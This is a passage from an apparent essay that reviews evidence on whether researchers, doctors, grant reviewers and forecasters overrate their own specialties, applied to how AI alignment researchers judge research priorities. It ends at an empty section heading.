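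Both groups ended up with identical information, but the pairs who knew their roles first disagreed more. Schwardmann and colleagues, who list the sample as 94, put the difference at 1.09 standard deviations for the fair settlement and 0.93 for the judge's award. The pairs who knew their roles first also failed to settle more often, 28% of the time against 6% for the others. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed this and related experiments in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and concluded that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. They also described a similar bias among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, but nobody had assigned those negotiators to their sides, and they had tactical reasons to exaggerate.

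The original estimate was probably too high. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment and found differences of 0.65 and 0.39 standard deviations, about half as big. The debating effects were smaller still, and their average over all three measures was about a fifth of the average across seven laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may favour large effects and that laboratory researchers may pick topics that leave plenty of room for bias.

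Little and Nunnari varied the timing of information to separate two possible sources of a stake: belonging to a side and having to argue for it. In their first experiment, 1,500 Americans, split about evenly between Democrats and Republicans, considered six real state ballot propositions. Each proposition had supporters and opponents among politicians of both parties, so the experimenters could truthfully show either Democratic supporters and Republican opponents or the reverse. Participants also read a short argument for or against each proposition, and the experimenters randomised whether they showed the argument or the politicians' positions first.

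Support was about 12 percentage points higher among people who saw their own party in favour than among those who saw it against. Reading a favourable argument instead of an unfavourable one changed support by only about 4 points. Participants also rated arguments about 10 points higher out of 100 when they agreed with the conclusion. These results are consistent with motivated reasoning, but people who sincerely trust their party and their own judgment would respond the same way. If loyalty had distorted how people read the argument, the endorsement should have mattered more when they saw it before the argument. It did not, and the data rule out an extra effect of much more than 1 point.

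The second experiment left out parties. Another 1,500 people considered three of the propositions and wrote an argument for a randomly assigned side, knowing that a persuasive argument could earn them a bonus. Everyone read four short pieces of information, some before learning their side and others after. People who argued for the proposition ended up more supportive of it than people who argued against it, by 7.1 points if they learned their side after reading and by 11.8 points if they knew it beforehand.

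People's opinions began to drift towards their assigned side while they were still reading, and Little and Nunnari estimate that this drift explains about half of the extra 4.7 points. They found no clear sign that people remembered convenient information better. Most of the total effect did not depend on biased reading, since building a case still moved people 7.1 points when they learned their side only after reading.

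The evidence that arguing for a position biases people is stronger than the evidence that party loyalty does not. Little and Nunnari acknowledge that their ballot propositions had no established link to either party, which may be why loyalty had so little effect. An alignment researcher may care much more about a rival camp's views than a voter cares about an obscure ballot proposition. A test of order also cannot detect every kind of bias.

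Researchers who write grant proposals do something similar to what these participants did. They look for reasons why one agenda matters, arrange them to persuade a reviewer, and stand to gain money if the proposal succeeds. It is reasonable to infer that writing proposals for interpretability makes people think more highly of it, but none of these experiments studied grant proposals. The effect could be larger for researchers, because they spend weeks on a proposal and then write another for the same agenda, while a debater gets a new motion every round. It could also be smaller, because researchers usually believe in the agenda already, so their opinion of it can't rise as much.

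### Past investment and past choices

Researchers also acquire a stake by putting years into a subject. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested a much smaller investment in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). The first 60 people to buy season tickets at a university theatre expected to pay $15. The box office randomly assigned them to pay full price or receive a discount of $2 or $7. They all held the same tickets and had already spent the money, whether or not they attended. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used about 4.1 tickets on average, compared with about 3.3 in each discount group. In the second half of the season, the groups no longer differed reliably.

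The theatre experiment measured attendance, which doesn't show what people believed, since someone can go to a play without expecting it to be good. But in one of Arkes and Blumer's questionnaire studies, people who imagined having already spent money on a project thought it more likely to succeed than people who considered the same project with nothing spent. That judgment is closer to a researcher's belief that an agenda will succeed, although the money was hypothetical. The theatre effect faded, but a similar effect in researchers may not, because ticket buyers paid once and researchers invest more every year.

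Choosing something can also make people like it more. In Jack Brehm's 1956 experiment, women students at the University of Minnesota rated eight household products, chose one of two to take home, and then rated them all again. On average, they rated the product they had chosen higher the second time and the one they had turned down lower. Psychologists took this as evidence of cognitive dissonance, reasoning that people who have given up something attractive feel better if they come to think less of it. Dozens of later studies used the same design, known as the free-choice paradigm.

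In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected that the same pattern would appear even if choosing changed nothing, because ratings are imprecise and a choice gives further information about what someone already liked. Suppose a student would, on careful reflection, rate a radio 6 and a toaster 4, but at first she hastily rates both 5. She then chooses the radio because she prefers it. If her next ratings are closer to her actual preferences, she gives 6 and 4, so the gap grows from 0 to 2 points although her liking for the products never changed.

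Chen and Risen tested the objection by having some participants rate the items twice before choosing. The choice came too late to affect either set of ratings, yet the second set still favoured the item they later chose more than the first did. Much of the older evidence therefore could not show how far choosing had changed people's minds.

The same problem arises for researchers who chose their field. Suppose a new doctoral student rates interpretability and alignment theory 7 each, goes into interpretability, and five years later rates them 9 and 6. Commitment may have changed the student's opinion. But the student may also have preferred interpretability from the start, and chosen it for that reason, after giving hasty ratings that didn't reflect the preference. Measuring opinions before and after people enter a specialty is therefore not enough to separate motivated reasoning from selection.

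Later researchers corrected the design and still found an effect. One approach is to subtract the change in ratings among people who choose only after rating everything twice. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that had corrected the design and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Another approach is to make the choice meaningless. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan told people they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed too briefly to see, when the screen had shown only nonsense. People later rated their supposed choice higher, but not when a computer had chosen for them. So choosing does seem to change preferences, though by less than the original design suggested. However, these studies measured how much people liked things, not whether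 they believed claims that could be false, such as a claim about what alignment needs most.

### Biases that people knowingly accept

Kunda's account assumes that people want to see themselves as objective and do not notice when they are biased. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found an exception. In two surveys of 347 people in total, participants said whether they believed statements such as "God exists" and "people have free will", which way their evidence pointed, and whether believing each statement would make them more useful to society or a better friend.

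In a study by Cusimano and Lombrozo, participants believed a statement 90% of the time when they thought their evidence favoured it, and 17% of the time when they thought it did not. For the fifth of beliefs they considered most morally valuable, the second figure rose to 43%, and they mostly felt justified. Practical benefits, such as an easier life or being liked, did not predict belief once the researchers accounted for moral value.

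These surveys could not show whether moral value caused the beliefs, so the next experiment assigned people to read about different findings. It used two real studies from the 1990s of how much restaurant customers in Houston tipped. The studies had similar methods, but one reported that ethnic minority customers tipped less than white customers, and the other found no difference. Each of the 1,070 participants read about one study. Some learned only its methods and aims, and others also learned its results. Participants who knew the study found a racial difference rated its quality at 3.49 out of 7, compared with 3.84 from those who didn't know the results. The study that found no difference was rated 3.65 by participants who knew its results and 3.63 by those who didn't.

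In a further experiment with 700 people, 53% accepted the finding of a racial difference, while 70% accepted the finding of no difference. Participants' guesses beforehand had leaned slightly towards a racial difference, so their earlier opinions do not easily explain this gap. People who rejected the finding of a difference said that a concern for respect had influenced them. They rated its influence on themselves about as high as on other participants, although people usually see more bias in others than in themselves. Most participants thought they had given this concern the right amount of weight.

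Many alignment researchers believe that lives depend on their field getting its priorities right. Some may feel that doubting a promising agenda, even in private, would do harm by discouraging the people working on it. If the results carry over, such a researcher might admit that this worry influences what they believe, and defend that influence. They would be less likely to recognise the influence of a salary or a reputation, since participants did not treat personal advantage as a good reason to believe something. This is an inference from statements about God and restaurant tips, and nobody has asked alignment researchers the same questions.

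### How large the effects are, and whether they compound

Herd's review, *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, collects typical effect sizes for different stages of thinking. The largest effect is on which evidence people choose. In a 2009 meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues, people's odds of choosing material that agreed with them were almost twice their odds of choosing material that did not. When people evaluate evidence, Herd estimates that they rate its quality 8% to 16% higher if they like its conclusion, which is about half a point on a seven-point scale. Effects on memory range from zero to about 10%, and some studies found that people remembered unwelcome arguments better.

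Strong views increase bias in evaluation. Taber and Lodge (2006) gave people plenty of time and told them to set their feelings aside, but those with strong political beliefs and more knowledge still showed a bias of 30% to 40%. These participants spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, and used the time mainly to find fault with them.

Most of these studies cannot separate motives from other causes of confirmation bias. An experiment by Dawson and colleagues (2002) on how people test a rule comes closer. Testing a rule properly means looking for cases that would break it. About half of the participants did this when the rule implied that they might die early or confirmed an unflattering stereotype about them, compared with about 15% of the others. People who wanted the rule to be false were better at testing it. Similarly, a researcher may test a rival agenda properly but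 fail to test their own that way, even though they have the skill to do so.

Expertise offers little protection against bias, according to Herd. Early reports that knowledgeable people are more biased failed to replicate, but knowledge and intelligence do not usually reduce bias either, because they help people justify conclusions as well as correct them. The results for debaters differ slightly. The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among those with more than the median years of experience and 10 among the rest, but the gap in confidence was no smaller. Experience may help people judge specific facts more than it helps them judge which side has the better case overall, and deciding how important a specialty is requires that kind of overall judgment. But experience was not randomly assigned, so the less biased debaters may simply have stayed in debating longer.

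Herd estimates the total bias by assuming that each stage of thinking supplies the material for the next, so modest biases build up into a large one. The table gives his factors for a careful scientist, who reads all sides, and for a typical thinker, modelled on the average participant in such studies.

| Stage | Careful scientist | Typical thinker | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
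| Framing the question | 1.25 | 1.25 | A guess |
| Selecting evidence | 1.1 | 1.9 | Hart's meta-analysis, for the typical thinker |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.12 | 1.12 | Middle of the 8% to 16% range |
| Remembering evidence | 1.1 | 1.1 | Studies of recall |
| Colleagues' influence on all four stages | 1.69 | 3.08 | Assumed to be about as large as the individual effects |
| All factors multiplied | 2.86 | 9.01 | |
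| Reduced for biases that conflict | 2.30 | 6.60 | |
| A belief that deserves 50% becomes | 69% | 86% | |

He also gives 58% for someone who works hard against bias and 97% for someone in an echo chamber.

Hart's meta-analysis supports the claim that people select evidence that supports their views, but it does not show how far this moves their beliefs. If each article should multiply the odds by 1.1 in the direction it argues, someone who reads four articles that support their view and two that oppose it ends up with odds 1.21 times too high. Someone who reads 40 and 20 ends up with odds nearly seven times too high, although the ratio is the same. Herd's factor of 1.9 lies between these, but so do many other values. The value matters a great deal because selection, by the individual and through colleagues, is the only difference between the columns that end at 69% and 86%.

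We can compare the factors for evaluating and remembering evidence with experiments that measured final beliefs. Debaters could not freely research their motions, and Little and Nunnari decided what their participants read, so selecting sources played little part in either case. The factors for evaluation and memory multiply to 1.12 × 1.1, or 1.23. Herd's reduction lowers this to 1.16, which raises 50% to about 54%. Opposing debaters' factual beliefs differed by 7.2 points, so if each side moved equally far from a neutral 50%, it reached 53.6%. Little and Nunnari's participants who knew their side in advance would have reached about 56%. These results are close to 54%, though some of the agreement may be luck, because debaters and participants could still choose which arguments to think about.

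Experiments therefore support a shift of about 4 to 6 points from a short-lived stake. The rest of the rise to 69% or 86% comes from framing, selecting evidence and colleagues, and the values for these are guesses or depend on an uncertain conversion. Herd himself doubts that the figure for selection applies to experts, who usually know the main evidence on every side and choose only which parts to take seriously.

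His total could also be too low, because it leaves out what happens when people adopt each other's opinions and then treat the resulting agreement as independent support. As a sign that the total can be very large, Herd cites a 57-point gap between Republicans and Democrats over whether the 2020 US election was stolen. But people choose their party partly because of what they already believe, which could explain some of that gap.

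### From an hour's stake to a career

Participants in these experiments held their stakes only briefly. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and an hour to argue, and online participants finished within a single survey. The longest experiment followed ticket buyers for one theatre season. The participants were mostly students or paid survey respondents, and the debaters averaged about 21 years old. None of the experiments recruited working scientists to judge the importance of their own field.

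An alignment researcher's income, reputation and friendships may be tied to the same specialty for twenty years. The debating results suggest that a gap lasts when people keep having to defend their side, and researchers defend theirs in talks and applications. But researchers also know far more about their subject than a debater can learn in 15 minutes, and they can take as long as they like to reconsider. A shift of 5 points would matter to someone torn between two specialties but would rarely overturn a clear judgment. Nobody knows how large the shift would be when the stake lasts for decades.

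Field studies cover longer periods than laboratory experiments but are less controlled. Schwardmann and colleagues cite work by Di Tella and colleagues (2007) on squatters, some of whom received legal title to their land almost at random. The new owners became more favourable to free markets. Their stake was real and lasting, but owning property may also have taught them something about markets that the other squatters couldn't learn.

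Finance professionals had even more at stake. Before the crash of 2007–8, sales staff at mortgage providers did worse with their own property investments than people outside the business. Financial advisers put their own savings into the same underperforming funds they earned commission for selling. They evidently believed their own advice, since they lost money by following it. But these people chose their jobs, and those who were already optimistic about property may have been more likely to go into mortgages.

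## How doctors, grant reviewers and risk forecasters judge their own fields

Doctors, grant reviewers and risk forecasters also have a long-term stake in their fields, and researchers have compared how they judge their own area with how outsiders judge it. Because these people weren't randomly assigned to their specialties, the comparisons can't isolate the effect of motives as an experiment can. But for some of the judgments, there was later evidence about who had been right.

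### Urologists, radiation oncologists and prostate cancer

When prostate cancer has not spread, a urologist can remove the prostate or a radiation oncologist can treat it with radiation. *Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists* (Fowler et al., 2000) reports a 1998 mail survey of a random sample of US doctors in both specialties, answered by 504 urologists and 559 radiation oncologists. For a man with a moderate-grade tumour and more than ten years to live, 93% of urologists preferred surgery, while 72% of radiation oncologists thought surgery and external radiation were equivalent. For most tumour types, each group was more likely to recommend the treatment it provided.

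The two groups said they gave patients similar estimates of the risk of complications, so they must have disagreed about how well each treatment controls the cancer, or about how to weigh that against the complications.

A British trial later compared the treatments by randomly assigning 1,643 men to surgery, radiotherapy or active monitoring, in which doctors test the patient regularly and treat him if the cancer seems to be progressing. Hamdy and colleagues (2023) reported deaths and cancer spread after a median of 15 years, and Donovan and colleagues (2016) reported side effects after six years.

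| Assigned to | Died of prostate cancer | Cancer spread | Wore pads for urine leakage at six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 2.2% | 4.7% | 17% |
| Radiotherapy | 2.9% | 5.0% | 4% |
| Active monitoring | 3.1% | 9.4% | 8% |

The differences in deaths could easily be due to chance, so on survival, the radiation oncologists who called the treatments equivalent were closer to the truth than the urologists who preferred surgery, although neither group had this evidence in 1998. The radiation oncologists were not necessarily less biased, because surgery was the established treatment and "equivalent" may have been the most favourable thing they could plausibly say about radiation.

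Both specialties may also have made the same error, which comparing them with each other would not reveal. In Fowler's survey, neither group favoured watchful waiting, except for men with short life expectancies and the least threatening tumours. Yet men in the trial's monitoring group were about as likely to survive as those treated immediately. The trial is imperfect evidence of this error, because watchful waiting usually involved less testing than active monitoring, and about 60% of the monitored men eventually had surgery or radiotherapy. But many of the others avoided the side effects of treatment that both specialties would have recommended.

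### What patients and payment explain

Fowler's questionnaire described the same patients to every doctor, so the urologists' preference for surgery did not reflect differences between patients. *Two specialists two recommendations* (2023) covers 108 real patients who each consulted both kinds of doctor. Surgery made up 79% of the urologists' recommendations, and radiation 68% of the radiation oncologists'. The two doctors agreed for only 33 patients. When they disagreed, the urologist more often recommended surgery, while the radiation oncologist tended to call the two treatments equally appropriate, much as in 1998. About a third of the patients received a treatment that only one of their doctors had recommended.

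Kim, Gross and colleagues repeated the national survey with a new sample of 1,366 specialists. About half replied, and urologists still leaned towards surgery at every level of risk. Angela Fagerlin, an author of the 2023 comparison, told Urology Times that the early surveys had caused "a little bit of an uproar" by suggesting bias.

Specialists could form different opinions of a treatment because they see different patients. A urologist usually makes the diagnosis and decides whether to send the patient to a radiation oncologist. According to the medical journal Prescrire, a study of US patients found that this decision depended more on the urologist's own views and the distance to a radiotherapy centre than on the patient's condition. Radiation oncologists also treat men whose cancer has returned after surgery, but have no reason to see the men whom surgery cured. This experience could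 lower their opinion of surgery even without motivated reasoning.

Payment is harder to separate from training, because a US urologist who believes in surgery usually also earns money from it. Jean Mitchell (2013) studied a case where urologists' financial incentives changed but their surgical training did not. Some urology practices had bought equipment for an expensive form of radiotherapy, so they earned money when their patients chose radiation. Their use of it rose from 13% to 32% of patients, while in comparable practices that had not bought the equipment it rose only from 14% to 16%.

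A directional motive would produce this kind of change over time. However, Mitchell measured what the practices did, and doctors can prescribe a profitable treatment without thinking it better. Urologists who already thought well of radiotherapy may also have been more likely to buy the equipment. Her findings show that payment can affect practice a great deal, but not how much of the 1998 disagreement came from payment and how much from training.

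### Separating knowledge from favour in grant review

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research, committees of working scientists score grant applications. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li asked whether these reviewers favour applicants whose work is close to their own, and whether they judge those applicants more accurately. A 2013 draft of the paper quotes a reviewer describing how a neurotoxicologist on such a committee thinks: "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science."

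Li's method relies on the different effects of knowledge and favouritism. A reviewer who knows an area well can tell good applications from bad ones, which helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones, while favouritism towards the area helps everyone in it. The invented figures below show each applicant's chance of funding.

| Applicant | Reviewer from another area | Reviewer who knows the area better | Reviewer who favours the area | Reviewer who does both |
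|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15% | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Average | 20% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Strong | 25% | 35% | 30% | 40% |

A reviewer's knowledge widens the gap between strong and weak applicants' scores from 10 points to 30, and favour adds 5 points to every score. When a reviewer has both, we can detect the knowledge from the wider gap and the favour from the rise in the average applicant's score.

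To use this method on real committees, Li needed to know how good each application was, including the rejected ones. NIH applicants have often nearly finished the research they propose, so they tend to publish it even if they don't get the grant. Li matched almost 100,000 applications to articles that the applicants published soon after the review, and counted how often other scientists cited those articles.

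Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But reviewers tend to cite good scientists, so the applicants they cite might win more grants on merit. To separate the two effects, Li used the difference between a committee's "permanent" members, who serve for four years, and its temporary ones. The two groups have similar scientific records, but permanent members have more influence. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. For example, two permanent members might have cited one applicant, and two temporary members another. If the two applicants are equally good on average, any advantage for the first comes from the greater influence of the reviewers close to their work.

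In the 2013 draft, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, the same effect as a quarter-standard-deviation improvement in quality. Committees were also better at recognising good work when a permanent member was close to it, and the correlation Li used to measure this was over 50% higher. Close reviewers' expertise therefore helps keep out weaker applications that their favouritism would let in. According to the American Economic Association's summary (2017), Li estimated that excluding these reviewers would lower the average quality of funded research by about 3%. In the published paper, Li writes that the benefits of expertise only "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

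Citations are an imperfect measure of quality here because most come from people in the same area. If neurotoxicologists overrate neurotoxicology, they may also cite each other's papers more than the work deserves, which would make some of their favouritism as reviewers look like good judgment. Li's measure of closeness also includes personal ties, since a reviewer who has cited someone may know and like them. The 3.1% is therefore only a rough guide to how much reviewers favour their own subject.

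### Why other reviewers were harsher on work close to their own

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found an effect in the opposite direction. They ran a competition for research ideas on hormone-related disease at a US medical school. Each of 142 faculty members scored the likely impact of 15 proposals randomly assigned from a pool of 150. Evaluators worked alone and did not know who had written the proposals. A librarian gave each proposal the standard keywords used to index medical articles, and the researchers compared these with the keywords of each evaluator's publications.

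Evaluators whose expertise was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower, on a scale from 1 to 10, than those whose expertise was furthest from it. Proposals were assigned at random, so the gap did not arise because the closest evaluators received worse ones. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more in a proposal, and that most of what they notice is flaws. Applicants describe the merits of their own proposals, but it may take a specialist to see that the method won't work.

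Evaluators could instead have been marking down their competitors. Boudreau and colleagues reasoned that competitors would be especially harsh on the closest proposals, or on close proposals that were also novel. They found neither pattern. Scores fell steadily with closeness, and senior evaluators behaved like junior ones. Rivalry that grows gradually with closeness would also explain the steady fall, but the evaluators had published about ten times as much as the applicants, so few were likely to be direct competitors. Gallo (2016) also reported that reviewers with more expertise tend to give harsher scores.

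Li's reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed them in a meeting, so they could favour a colleague or argue for a school of thought, which Boudreau's evaluators could not do. A score also combines opinions of the topic and the plan, and a specialist can be generous about one and strict about the other.

Suppose an outsider gives a proposal 6 out of 10. A specialist overrates the topic by 1 point but deducts 2 points for flaws, and so gives it 5. If the specialist learns that the applicant has solved such problems before, they may deduct only half a point, which raises the score to 6.5. The specialist overrates the topic by the same amount both times, but looks harsh in the first case, as in Boudreau's competition, and generous in the second, as on Li's committees. Nobody has measured the overrating and the deductions separately, so this example shows only that the two findings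 are compatible.

An interpretability researcher who harshly criticizes most interpretability papers can still overrate the field, because finding fault with a paper is different from doubting that its subject matters. Strictness towards colleagues is therefore not evidence against bias towards one's own specialty.

*Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) examined 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder. Only scores from evaluators who knew a proposal's subject well predicted how much the funded researchers would publish and how often others would cite their work. These experts were usually right about proposals they disliked but made large errors about those they liked, many of which did worse than expected.

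Franzoni and colleagues suggest that experts may exaggerate the impact of their own area, suffer from confirmation bias, or deliberately promote weak proposals in their field, but they did not test these explanations. Some of the disappointment is inevitable, because a proposal ranked at the top can only do as well as predicted or worse. The foundation did not assign evaluators at random, and only funded proposals had results to measure, which the researchers tried to correct for statistically. If their finding holds, a funder should give more weight to a specialist's objections than to their enthusiasm.

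### Specialists and superforecasters on the risk of extinction

Grant reviewers mostly compare projects. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came closer to judging how much a whole subject matters, because they estimated how likely different dangers were to wipe out humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Of these, 80 were experts, including specialists in AI, biological, nuclear and climate risk, and 89 were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants could discuss their forecasts in teams and win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

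The institute published the long-run forecasts in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The table gives the median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100.

| Cause | Specialists in that risk | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Any cause | 6% (all experts) | 1% |

For all three causes, the specialists estimated a higher risk than the superforecasters did, by a factor of about 7 for nuclear war and 100 for engineered pathogens. The two groups' estimates were closer for less extreme events. Nuclear specialists gave an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and superforecasters gave 4%.

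Experts seem to have been more worried than superforecasters about other people's subjects as well as their own. Suppose each specialist had agreed with the superforecasters about everything except their own risk. An AI specialist would then replace the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI with 3%, which raises the total risk from 1% to about 3.6%. The same calculation gives about 2% for a specialist in pathogens and 1.5% for a nuclear specialist. All three are well below the median expert's 6%. The calculation is rough, because medians for different questions do not add up exactly, but it suggests that much of the difference came from experts giving higher estimates in general. People who expect catastrophes may be more likely to study them, or studying any catastrophe may make the others seem more likely.

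Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the superforecasters and specialists did not converge, although the organisers had hoped they would. If the specialists had simply known more, their arguments should have moved the superforecasters towards them. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. After weeks of reading and discussion, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. The institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. But the experiment gives little support to the idea that outsiders disagree only because they haven't seen what specialists have seen.

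### Who forecast better

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that everyone had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters most of all. Across three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, AI specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI specialists had given a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%, to the gold-medal performance that AI systems achieved at the Olympiad in July 2025.

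In climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress. The specialists' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

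In both subjects, the specialists expected more change in their own area than the superforecasters did, which made them look perceptive about AI and naive about climate technology. A habit of expecting a lot of change in one's own field would produce both results, so the AI specialists' success doesn't show that they lacked this habit. But there were so few questions that the pattern may be a coincidence.

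Specialists answering within their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and the small differences between groups could have been due to chance. The typical individual in either group did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change.

The institute also checked whether forecasters' short-term accuracy was correlated with their estimates of risk by 2100, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. The results so far therefore cannot show whether 3% or 0.38% is the better estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. More questions resolve in 2030, but they will test forecasts over only eight years.

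### Using specialists' judgments in alignment

An alignment funder has to decide which projects to support within a specialty and how much money each specialty should get. The evidence from grant review supports asking specialists about the projects, since Li, and Franzoni and colleagues, found that specialists judge work in their own area better than outsiders do. That evidence doesn't support letting specialists set their area's share of the budget, which requires comparing that area with others they know less well.

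Averaging answers from several specialties would help if their errors point in different directions. The median forecast in the tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. A panel of urologists and radiation oncologists in 1998 might have reached a balanced view of surgery and radiation but still undervalued monitoring, which neither specialty would have recommended to most patients. Theorists, interpretability researchers and evaluators might likewise reach a fair compromise among their own areas while undervaluing work that none of them does.

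The tournament gives funders no reason to think that the researchers who best predict the next experiment are also better judges of what will matter in 20 years, since its most accurate forecasters held no distinctive view of the long run. Citations would be no better as a guide to importance, because they largely reflect what other specialists think.

Doctors could settle part of their disagreement because they agreed that a patient's survival mattered and could randomly assign 1,643 men to different treatments. Alignment researchers can't run a similar trial of research priorities, because they have only one world in which to see whether a catastrophe happens.

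## Surveys of AI safety researchers

Fowler's survey could compare urologists with radiation oncologists because both groups judged the same treatments for the same patients. An equivalent survey in alignment would ask theorists, interpretability researchers and evaluators to rate all three areas and say which one they work in. Nobody appears to have published one, so it is unknown how much AI safety researchers favor their own specialty. Existing surveys cover parts of this comparison.

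### A ranking with different judges for each area

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed ranking. It divides technical work on AI reliability and security, which includes alignment as well as subjects such as cybersecurity and privacy, into 20 categories and 105 sub-areas. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and saw only the sub-areas in those categories.

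Respondents rated each sub-area from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. A high importance rating meant they agreed that solving the sub-area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. A high tractability rating meant they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to give each sub-area a score out of 25.

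In O'Brien and colleagues' survey of experts, forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow had the highest score, 21.25. Tests of dangerous knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats came second, and tests for deception and related behaviour came third. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that experts favour practical evaluation over theory.

But different respondents rated different areas. The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, or about ten each, so a typical respondent left some 95 sub-areas unrated. Suppose an evaluations researcher and a theorist both consider their two areas equally important, but the evaluations researcher rates more generously and would give both 5, while the theorist would give both 4. If each rates only their own area, evaluations will score one point higher than theory.

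Many of the scores also depend on very few people. Of the 76 sub-areas in the ranking, 29, including six of the top ten, had only three or four ratings for importance. Three people rated the importance of the top sub-area, and all gave it 5. If a fourth had given it 2, it would have fallen to joint eighth. The survey's remaining 29 sub-areas had too few ratings to rank. Every sub-area of fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy is missing for this reason, not because respondents thought it unimportant.

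O'Brien and colleagues recruited respondents mainly by inviting researchers who had written key papers in each sub-area, and told them that the survey would guide funders. Respondents who wanted more money for an area therefore had a reason to rate it highly, whether or not they believed it deserved the rating.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anonymity "prevents confirming if experts were biased toward their own research areas". They had steered respondents towards rating the areas they worked in, partly to make any such bias more uniform. The ranking's order would then be right only if specialists in every area inflated their ratings by about the same amount. If evaluators added 0.8 points and theorists 0.2, two equally important areas would be rated 0.6 points apart. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a future survey could ask respondents for their areas of expertise. That would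 reveal a gap between specialists' and outsiders' ratings only if people also rated areas they don't work in.

All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one sub-area 4 or higher for both importance and tractability. O'Brien and colleagues see this as a sign of broad optimism that funders should take seriously. People who overrated their own fields would give such answers, but so would many unbiased people, because one highly rated sub-area is enough. If someone has a 40% chance of rating any one sub-area this highly and rates ten independently, they have a 99% chance of doing so at least once.

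### Low marks from people who chose the area

Some respondents gave low marks to areas they had chosen as matching their expertise. The table shows a selection of the ratings for importance.

| Category | Sub-area | Number of ratings | Average importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations for specific dangers | Deception, scheming and persuasion | 4 | 4.75 |
| Interpretability | Checking and applying interpretability methods | 8 | 4.38 |
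| Interpretability | Features and circuits inside models | 7 | 3.43 |
| Safety theory | Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | 3.92 |
| Safety theory | Embedded agency (agents that are part of the world they reason about) | 11 | 3.55 |
| Safety theory | Causal incentives | 10 | 2.90 |
| Theory of deep learning | Optimization and loss landscapes | 3 | 2.00 |

The theory of deep learning is the mathematical study of how neural networks learn. Its four sub-areas averaged between 2.00 and 2.67 for importance, and three of them took the last three places in the whole ranking. This would be hard to explain if everyone strongly overrated their own area.

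The evidence is weaker than it looks, because each of these sub-areas had only three raters, possibly the same three people. Respondents could also choose several categories, so the raters may have specialized mainly in something else. People who study how networks learn may also value the subject as science and think it worth funding without claiming that it would prevent 100 deaths. The question may therefore not have measured the belief they have a stake in.

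Safety theory is a better test, since its purpose is to make AI safe. Its six sub-areas had 10 to 12 raters each and averaged between 2.90 and 3.92, well below the top-rated evaluations. But the averages don't show how divided raters were on verifiable architectures. The published average and variance fit only two possible sets of twelve ratings. In either set, seven or eight people gave the maximum of 5, and three or four gave 1 or 2. The seven raters of research on features and circuits were also divided: four or five gave it a 4 or 5, and the others gave it a 1 or 2. By contrast, all 16 people who rated the detection of hidden capabilities, a kind of evaluation, gave it at least a 3.

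The high marks for verifiable architectures may have come from people who work on them and the low marks from people with a side interest in theory. In that case, specialists rated their own area much higher than others did, but nobody can see this in the survey results. Alternatively, the specialists may disagree about whether the work matters, which would be evidence against a strong shared bias.

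Specialists can give their own field a low rating and still rate it higher than informed outsiders would. If the three people who gave optimization theory an average of 2.00 were specialists in it, and informed outsiders would have given it 1.2, the specialists' rating would be 0.8 points higher.

### Surveys that asked people outside the area

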